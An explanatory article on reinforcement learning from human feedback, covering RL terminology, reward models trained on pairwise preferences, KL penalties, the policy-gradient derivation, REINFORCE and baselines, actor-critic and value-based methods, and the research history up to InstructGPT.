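# The reinforcement learning loop in RLHF: how reward-model scores update a language model

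## The parts of the loop and the words for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT soon after. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the InstructGPT recipe as three stages applied to a pretrained model: fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 example answers, fitting the scoring model on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The last stage is a loop of generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the language model. Most of its vocabulary comes from older work on reinforcement learning, where the learner was typically a robot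 or a game player and the score came from its environment.

### Agent, environment and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's best-known textbook, splits every problem into an agent, which learns, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives a probability for each action available in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

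CartPole is a small example that many courses use. A pole stands hinged on a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* specifies, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward of +1. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. An untrained policy pushes more or less at random, and the pole soon falls. Over many episodes, the agent shifts probability towards pushes that keep the pole up for longer.

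What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, balancing the pole for 200 steps gives a return of 200, and balancing it for 500 gives 500. With γ = 0.99, the same two episodes have returns of about 87 and 99, so the last 300 steps add little. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it determines how much immediate reward the agent will give up for later reward. A state's value is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The value is high when the pole is nearly upright and low when it is tilted 11 degrees and still falling.

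The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always treats the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The chapter also warns about the choice of reward, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. This warning matters more in RLHF because the reward there is itself an estimate learned from data.

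### A language model as the agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The text supplied at the start is the prompt, x, and the generated text is the completion, y. The classical terms carry over as follows.

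| Term | CartPole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | Probabilities of left and right, given four numbers | Probability of each possible next token, given the text so far |
| State | Position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | The prompt and the tokens generated so far |
| Action | One push | The next token |
| What produces the next state | Physics | Appending the token to the text |
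| Episode | One attempt at balancing | One completion |
| Reward | +1 at every step | Usually one score for the whole completion |
| Discount factor (γ) | 1 or a little below | Almost always 1 |

These terms fit language models well, with a few oddities. Once the policy has chosen a token, the next state is certain. The policy also starts as a competent pretrained model, whereas a CartPole agent starts from random weights. The reward arrives only at the end, which is why γ is 1. Lambert argues that since the score judges the complete response, discounting would reduce the credit of early tokens for no good reason. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive credit for less than 1% of the final score. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for models that act over many real steps, such as calling tools or browsing the web.

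*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, instead treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. Reinforcement learning researchers call a one-action problem like this a bandit. The choice mainly affects whether each token gets its own estimate of how well it did or all the tokens in a response share one. It doesn't change the probability of a response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

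Training code works with the logarithms of token probabilities, called log-probabilities, because the product of many probabilities can be too small for the number formats in which these models run. For example, 500 tokens at probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, but a log-probability of about −347. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If a three-token completion has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09, and their natural logarithms (−0.69, −1.61 and −0.11) add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely token.

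A setting called the temperature, T, controls how varied the completions are. The network computes a raw number z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). If there are only two tokens and their raw numbers differ by 1, the token with the higher number has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Its chance rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%, and all completions of a given prompt become the same, so comparing them provides no training signal. However, Lambert names sampling at temperatures above zero as one source of noise in that signal.

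### The models involved

Up to four networks take part, and each usually starts as a copy of a language model.

The policy is the model being trained, which people will eventually use. It generates the completions, and its weights change throughout the run.

The reward model takes a prompt and its completion and outputs one number. Developers train it before the reinforcement learning run and, in the standard setup, keep it frozen during the run. Between runs, some developers retrain it on new comparisons.

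The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. It computes how probable the policy's completions would have been under the original weights, which shows how far training has moved the policy. It doesn't generate any text itself.

Only some methods use a value function, chiefly proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early RLHF systems. At each token, the value function predicts the reward still to come, and the loop uses that prediction to measure whether a completion is going better or worse than expected. Unlike the reward model, it has to train during the run, because the expected reward changes as the policy improves. In PPO, as Lambert notes, it is another large language model, so omitting it saves a lot of memory. Several newer methods instead estimate the expected reward from other completions of the same prompt.

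### How pairwise choices become scores

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so each training example for a reward model usually consists of a prompt, the answer a person chose, and the answer they rejected. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula (1952) converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first: P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and the larger loss produces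 a stronger correction to the weights. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and both scores belong to answers to the same prompt. Add any number c(x) to every score for prompt x and it cancels:

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Scores of 4 and 2 give the first answer the same 88% chance of being preferred as scores of 104 and 102. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the scores have no unique values without a further constraint. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that, for reward models, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts.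 If an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the cooking answer is not necessarily better. The network does output scores at some definite level for each prompt, but the comparisons it was trained on do not determine that level.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the appendix to Lambert's text, gives the standard formula:

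KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i. In RLHF, P is the policy and Q is the reference model. Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping P and Q in the same example gives 0.51. If the policy gives some text substantial probability, the divergence grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that text approaches zero.

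Real completions have too many possible texts to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. For each completion the policy generates, the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, then averages these differences. In the example, a sampled "yes" contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and a sampled "no" contributes −1.61. A single sample can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence cannot. A coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

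### One pass of the loop

For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation, suitable for a child, of why the sky is blue. The policy generates four completions, and the software stores each one with the log-probabilities of its tokens. A completion stored this way is called a rollout. The reward model scores the four completions 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3. The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens, which the software uses to calculate the penalty for drift.

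Leaving the penalty aside, the average score is 0.5. This average is the baseline, an estimate of what the prompt usually yields. Subtracting it from each completion's score gives the advantages, which are +0.7, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.8. The subtraction also removes any arbitrary constant in the scores for this prompt. The update then changes the policy's weights slightly, so that the tokens of the first two completions become more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the last two less probable. The policy can learn only from answers it happened to produce, because nobody tells it what a better answer would have been.

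In practice, each pass covers a batch of prompts. The next pass starts with new completions from the updated policy, because the update changed the probabilities that produced the old ones. Data generated by the current version of the policy are called on-policy. Lambert says a run often takes thousands or even millions of batches.

As of 2026, this loop is one of several training stages. In the recipes Lambert describes, it follows supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning phase also includes training on problems whose answers software can check. Some developers, including those of Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, finish by training a single model to match a group of specialised ones.

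## From a reward to a change in the weights

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. Training software computes how a small change in each weight would change a measure of error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This works only if a chain of differentiable steps connects the weights to the error. Next-word prediction has such a chain, since the error depends on the probability the network gave the actual next word.

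In reinforcement learning, random sampling prevents the reward from being usefully differentiated with respect to the model's weights. The weights determine the probabilities of the tokens, the software draws tokens from those probabilities, and the reward depends only on the tokens drawn. If someone changes one weight very slightly and repeats the draw with the same random numbers, the text and the reward almost always stay the same. Occasionally a different token comes out and the reward jumps. The derivative of the reward with respect to the weight is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so it can't be used to improve the weight. A learned reward model doesn't solve this problem, because although the model is differentiable, its input is a finished text, and the gradient can't pass back through the random draw that produced each token.

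The expected reward, however, varies smoothly. If the policy answers "yes" with probability p, and only "yes" earns a reward of 1, then the expected reward is p, which changes a little whenever the weights change a little. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y)

where θ stands for all the weights of the policy and the sum runs over every possible completion y.

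### The log-derivative step

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of derivatives with respect to every weight. It points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probability needs differentiating:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) × ∇π(y|x)

This sum is exact, but it has too many terms to compute. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabularies of language models at 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, and even the low end allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ completions of 100 tokens. Sampling can't estimate the sum in this form either, because, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, it is not an expected value under the policy. Averaging over samples from the policy estimates a sum whose terms are weighted by π(y|x), but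 these terms are weighted by ∇π(y|x).

A rule from elementary calculus supplies the missing factor. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument:

∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x)

Multiplying both sides by π(y|x) gives

∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)]

where E means the average over completions drawn from the policy. Each term now carries its own probability, so sampling works. The software draws a completion, obtains its reward, and multiplies that number by the gradient of the completion's log-probability. One sample gives a very noisy estimate of ∇J, but its average over many samples is correct, which statisticians call unbiased. The reward enters only as a number, so it could equally come from a person, a program or another network.

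The derivative of log π(y|x) includes a division by π(y|x), which corrects for how often the policy samples each answer. A policy that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 will sample the first nine times as often. Without the division, the first answer would get most of the reinforcement just because the policy sampled it more often.

### Why the environment drops out

CartPole raises a further difficulty, because what happens next depends on physics as well as on the agent. The probability of a whole episode is a product of factors from both:

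p(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states, and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(episode) = log p(s₀) + log π(a₀|s₀) + log p(s₁|s₀, a₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + …

The starting state and the physics don't depend on the policy's weights, so the gradients of their terms are zero. Only the policy's own terms remain:

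∇log p(episode) = ∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …

The agent can therefore learn to balance the pole without knowing the equations of motion. The physics still affects which episodes occur, and so which samples the agent learns from, but the agent never has to differentiate those equations.

For a language model, appending a token to the text has only one possible result. Its probability is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so those terms would vanish anyway. The only other contribution from outside the policy is the choice of prompt, which doesn't depend on the weights. The gradient is then

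∇J = E[r(x, y) × Σ ∇log π(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎)]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the completion, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is everything generated before it. In the code that Lambert gives as typical, the program adds up the log-probabilities of a completion's tokens, multiplies the total by a number that says how good the completion was, and reverses the sign, because the software is built to minimise. Automatic differentiation does the rest.

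The policy gradient update is close to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probabilities of the tokens in every example, usually text written by a person. In the policy gradient, the policy generates the text itself, and the reward determines whether the update raises or lowers the log-probabilities of its tokens, and by how much.

### Williams's REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out this method as a rule for neural networks whose units behave randomly. A unit might output 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The environment evaluates the network's output with a single number, every unit receives that number, and each weight then changes by

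Δw = α(r − b)e

The learning rate α sets the size of the step and can't be negative. The rule subtracts the baseline b from the reward r. The last factor, e, is the derivative of the logarithm of the probability that the unit gave to the output it produced. Williams called it the characteristic eligibility. In current notation it is one entry of ∇log π. The name REINFORCE abbreviates this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

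Suppose a unit computes its firing probability p by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The eligibility is then e = (y − p) × input, where y is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't. If p is 0.2 and the input is 1, e is 0.8 when the unit fires and −0.2 when it doesn't. A reward above the baseline makes whichever output occurred more likely, and the change is larger when that output was unlikely.

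Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the average update over all the randomness in a trial. The inner product of this average with the gradient of expected reward is never negative, so the average update never points toward lower expected reward. If every learning rate is positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all weights share one learning rate, α, the average update equals α times the gradient exactly. The theorem requires that neither the baseline nor the learning rate depend on the output the unit has just produced. A single update can still easily point the wrong way, and the theorem doesn't establish where a long run ends up. Williams named the lack of a general convergence theory as a main disadvantage of the method.

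The paper also covers networks in which only the output units are random. Ordinary backpropagation then computes the eligibilities of all the weights. A language model fits this description well because the network calculates token probabilities deterministically, and randomness enters only when the software draws a token.

Williams then extended the rule to episodes of k time steps with a single reward at the end:

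Δw = α(r − b) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

To prove that the guarantee still holds, Williams imagined copying the network once for each time step, with all copies sharing the same weights. This gives one large network without loops, to which the earlier result applies. The derivative with respect to a shared weight is the sum of the derivatives for its copies, which is why the rule contains a sum. Each eligibility is available before the reward arrives, so an implementation needs only one running total per weight.

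RLHF uses this structure. The k steps are the tokens of a completion, each eligibility is the gradient of a token's log-probability, and the single reward is the score that the reward model gives the finished text. The form of the update is the same, although the network is much larger than the ones Williams simulated. Later methods keep this form but change how r − b is computed and how far one update may go.

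Williams found REINFORCE generally slow, and the episodic version especially so, because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the steps. This weakness carries over to RLHF. If a 500-token answer contains one false sentence and scores badly, the rule applies the same negative factor to all 500 tokens, including those in the correct sentences. The effects on harmless tokens tend to cancel only over many samples, as those tokens also appear in answers that score well. When rewards arrive along the way, the agent can do a little better by leaving earlier rewards out of an action's credit. An action can't influence those rewards, and Shen and colleagues show that omitting them doesn't change the expected gradient. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to omit.

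### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It assigns each answer a raw number, called a logit, and all three logits are 0. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities, so each answer has a probability of 1/3. For simplicity, the logits are themselves the weights being trained, and the learning rate is 0.3.

For a softmax policy, the eligibility of the sampled answer's logit is 1 minus its probability, here 2/3. The eligibility of every other logit is minus that answer's own probability, here −1/3. If the policy samples the first answer, the reward is 1 and there is no baseline, the changes are

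- first logit: 0.3 × 1 × 2/3 = +0.2
- second logit: 0.3 × 1 × (−1/3) = −0.1
- third logit: 0.3 × 1 × (−1/3) = −0.1

The first answer's probability rises from 0.333 to e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 2e^−0.1), or about 0.403. The other two fall to about 0.299 each.

Now suppose the three answers earn rewards of 11, 10 and 9. The table shows what a single update does for each answer the policy might sample, without a baseline and with b = 10.

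| Sampled answer | Reward | Logit changes, b = 0 | Its new probability | Logit changes, b = 10 | Its new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | +2.2, −1.1, −1.1 | 0.931 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.403 |
| Second | 10 | −1.0, +2.0, −1.0 | 0.909 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| Third | 9 | −0.9, −0.9, +1.8 | 0.882 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | 0.270 |

Without a baseline, whichever answer the policy samples becomes much more likely. Even the worst one rises from 33% to 88%. With the baseline, the worst answer becomes less likely when sampled, the best becomes more likely, and the probability of the middle one does not change.

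The average update is the same with or without the baseline. Each answer comes up a third of the time, so the first logit changes on average by (2.2 − 1.0 − 0.9)/3 = 0.1 without the baseline and (0.2 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.1 with it. The second logit's average change is 0 either way, and the third's is −0.1. But individual updates are much noisier without the baseline. The standard deviation of the change in the first logit is about 1.49 without it and 0.08 with it, so estimating the average change equally precisely without the baseline would take about 330 times as many samples.

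The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the same preferences in RLHF could produce rewards of 11, 10 and 9 or of 1, 0 and −1. An update rule without a baseline would behave very differently in the two cases, even though the difference between them has no meaning.

### Why the baseline doesn't bias the gradient

The equality of the averages holds in general. Subtracting b from the reward adds a term to the expected gradient, equal to minus the average of b × ∇log π(y|x). That average is zero:

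E[b × ∇log π(y|x)]
= b × Σ π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x)
= b × Σ ∇π(y|x)
= b × ∇Σ π(y|x)
= b × ∇1
= 0

The second line is the average written out as a sum, the third uses the log-derivative rule in reverse, and the fourth moves the gradient outside the sum. The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the three-answer example, the eligibility of the first logit is 2/3 when the policy samples the first answer and −1/3 when it samples either of the other two, and these values average to zero.

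The step from the first line to the second takes b outside the sum, which is valid only if b has the same value for every completion. It can depend on the prompt and, in a token-by-token version, on the text so far, but not on the token or completion that the policy has just sampled. In the extreme case, if b were the sampled completion's own reward, r − b would always be zero and the policy would never learn. An average that includes the completion's own score also breaks the condition, but less severely, as discussed under "Working out which answers did better than expected".

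The proof gives no reason to choose one baseline over another. Williams relied on simulations, in which a running average of past rewards sped up learning considerably. A natural choice is the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, which usually differs slightly from the average reward. Peter Dayan found only a slight gain from it in early simulations.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that variance alone doesn't determine how well a baseline works. They used a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the policy with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the step by the probability of the sampled action, so that rare actions produce large changes. They compared two baselines that give the same variance, one 0.5 above the variance-minimising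 value and the other 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. With the lower one, runs quickly settled on a single action, and some settled on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline makes r − b positive more often, so updates more often raise the probability of the action just sampled, and the policy tends to repeat it. They call this committal behaviour and prove that it can trap the natural policy gradient permanently on a suboptimal action, even with the variance-minimising baseline.

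Williams expected a similar trap for the ordinary rule when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax policies don't stay trapped in a one-step problem with a finite list of actions, no two of which have the same expected reward. In that setting, the rule without a baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. As in the example above, the sampled answer's logit rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Certainty then grows slowly enough that the policy keeps sampling at least one other action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose logits are linear functions of given features.

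These results describe the limit of infinitely many updates, but an RLHF run has a finite number of samples. They also don't cover a deep network that shares its weights across all prompts. In the example, one unlucky draw without a baseline left the worst answer with 88% of the probability, and the policy would need more samples to undo that. Reducing this noise is enough reason to use a baseline.

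### The policy gradient theorem

Williams's episodic rule credits every action with the reward of the whole episode. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, expressed the gradient in terms of individual states and actions. Their policy gradient theorem, in the notation used here, is

∇J = Σ d(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

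The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. The factor d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

The theorem shows that the gradient doesn't require the derivative of d(s), which would be very hard to estimate, even though d(s) changes with the policy. For example, when a CartPole policy changes, the pole passes through different positions. To prove the theorem, Sutton and colleagues write the value of a state as the average of Q over the actions the policy might take there, and then differentiate. The product rule gives one term for the change in the action probabilities in this state, and another for the change in the value of the next state. They expand the second term in the same way, one step later, and repeating this leaves a sum of terms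 of the first kind, one for each state the policy can reach, weighted by how often it gets there. Q(s, a) already accounts for where an action leads, so the sum includes the effect of ending up in different states.

Applying the log-derivative rule to the inner sum turns it into an average of Q(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s) over sampled actions. If the agent uses the return it received as an estimate of Q, the result is Williams's episodic rule again. It can also use a learned estimate of Q, which was the paper's main subject. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient remains exact if the estimate's training has converged and its derivatives with respect to its own weights match the policy's ∇log π. A separate neural network generally fails the second condition, so the gradient is only approximate. They also give the first proof that, under these conditions and with suitably shrinking step sizes,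 a method of this kind converges to a locally optimal policy for any differentiable function approximator.

The theorem also allows the agent to subtract any function of the state from Q, by the same argument as for b. Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of the state's value, V(s). What remains is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state.

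### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method trains the policy and a value function together. The policy is called the actor because it chooses the actions, and the value function is called the critic. Barto, Sutton and Anderson had built a system of this type by 1983, before REINFORCE.

The critic usually learns by temporal differences, that is, from the change between one prediction and the next. After each step, the agent computes

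δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that a critic for a language model predicts a final score of 0.5 for the answer so far, and 0.7 after the next token. No reward has arrived, and γ is 1, so δ = +0.2 and the actor makes that token more likely. If the answer then ends with one more token and an actual score of 0.4, that last step has δ = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The two differences add up to −0.1, which is the final score minus the first prediction. The critic has split the overall disappointment into a good step and a bad one, which the episodic REINFORCE rule can't do. The critic also adjusts its own predictions to make future differences smaller.

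If the critic's predictions were perfect, the average of δ for a given action would equal the advantage. A real critic makes mistakes that carry over into the actor's updates, so the method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed a class of these algorithms in which the actor and critic learn at different speeds, so that the critic can keep up with the changing policy. In a fuller version of the paper, they write that combining the two may converge more reliably than learning values alone, and faster than following the policy gradient alone. PPO is also an actor-critic method.

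Sutton and colleagues thought a learned value function, or critic, was essential for rapid learning. They noted that REINFORCE, which does not use one, had received relatively little attention because it learned much more slowly than methods that did. According to Yang and colleagues, policy-gradient methods without a critic are now the default in language-model training, for two practical reasons. Training can restart from the same prompt any number of times, so sampling many completions can reduce noise, whereas a robot would have to repeat a physical task. Leaving out the critic also saves memory. However, they report that a critic can still help when the policy produces very long chains of reasoning.

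### The value-based alternative

The other main branch of reinforcement learning doesn't need an explicit policy at all. The agent learns to predict the value of each action and then picks the action with the highest prediction. The best-known method is Q-learning. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published its convergence proof in the same volume of *Machine Learning* as Williams's paper. After each step, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

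Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose a CartPole agent estimates that a push to the left is worth 20. It pushes left and receives a reward of 1, and the better of the two pushes in the next state has an estimated value of 25. With γ = 1, the new target for the estimate is 1 + 25 = 26. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 20.6. The update doesn't depend on which policy chose the action, so Q-learning can reuse old data and data from other agents, while policy-gradient methods need fresh samples or a correction for stale ones.

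Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent stores each estimate separately and tries every action in every state repeatedly. Neither condition can be met for text. A language model's states are all possible beginnings of a text, and almost none of them will occur twice. The model therefore needs a neural network to generalise between states, and the proof no longer applies. By 2000, researchers had found simple problems in which Q-learning with function approximation never settles on a policy. Sutton and colleagues attributed this partly to choosing the action with the highest estimate, because an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can switch the agent to a different action. In policy-gradient methods, a small change in the weights changes the probabilities of actions only slightly.

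Value-based methods are rare in language work, and the difficulty of exploration explains this better than the usual reason, the number of possible actions. *QLASS* (2025) contrasts language with Atari games, which have 18 actions. A game-playing agent can discover good moves by occasionally acting at random, but random text almost never earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, calling it infeasible to build a network that evaluates every possible output. This is true of complete answers but less convincing for single tokens, because a language model already computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, and those numbers could serve as action values.

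Policy-gradient methods also suit pretrained models better than value-based methods do. A pretrained language model is already a fairly good policy, so a policy gradient can start improving it immediately. A value-based method has to reinterpret the model's outputs or add a new part to it. Language models are also meant to produce varied text, but always choosing the highest-valued action produces the same answer to a given prompt every time.

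Value-based methods are not necessarily worse for language. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, suspected that researchers had avoided them because updating estimates from other estimates seemed hard to keep stable at scale. Their method treats the logits as action values and fits them with a single error term for the whole completion, without a critic. On six mathematics benchmarks, it beat a leading critic-free policy-gradient method by 1.3 percentage points on average. It also outperformed PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that basic policy-gradient training gradually makes a model's outputs less diverse, and that Q-learning mitigates this.

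Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics problems with answers that software can check, so their results don't show which branch would do better with a reward model trained on human preferences. Yang and colleagues note that the choice between the families still rests on rules of thumb, because systematic comparisons across tasks, types of reward and model sizes are lacking.

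## Replacing the environment's reward with a learned model

The policy gradient needs one number for each completion, and its derivation doesn't depend on where that number comes from. In CartPole, a line of code supplies it, but nobody can write a line that recognises a good summary or a helpful answer. People can usually tell which of two answers or summaries is better, but a training run may need millions of scores, too many for people to provide. A reward model therefore learns from a small number of human judgements and scores the rest of the completions.

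### Learning a reward from video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the real reward. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and updated its policy to maximise a predicted reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from the choices collected so far, and the agent received its latest version.

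The predictor assigned a reward to every step. To compare two clips, the software added up the predicted rewards within each clip and put the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. With sums of 3 and 2, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This adjustment changes the 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%, and means that no prediction could exceed 95%.

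On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher real reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually precedes success, which gave the agent earlier feedback.

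Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved substantially on most games but failed to beat the first level of Qbert. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the simulated judge. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task without a ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

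### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. People chose the best of four texts, because reading the prompt takes time and comparing more texts per prompt makes better use of that time. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the predicted probability that a person chooses that text is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. If one text scores 1 and the others 0, its probability is 48%.

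For the style tasks, 5,000 judgements were enough. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and 20,000 judgements gave similar results. Training for summarisation used up to 60,000 judgements, and the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using one network for both the reward model and the policy. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million completions, while the reward model had at most 60,000 judgements. Keeping the reward model up to date took so many passes over its data that it overfitted.

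The following year, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) focused on Reddit posts and used larger models. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries and supervised the labellers closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

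InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers per prompt for the reward model, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled these pairs together, because each answer then appeared in several separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. The prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels.

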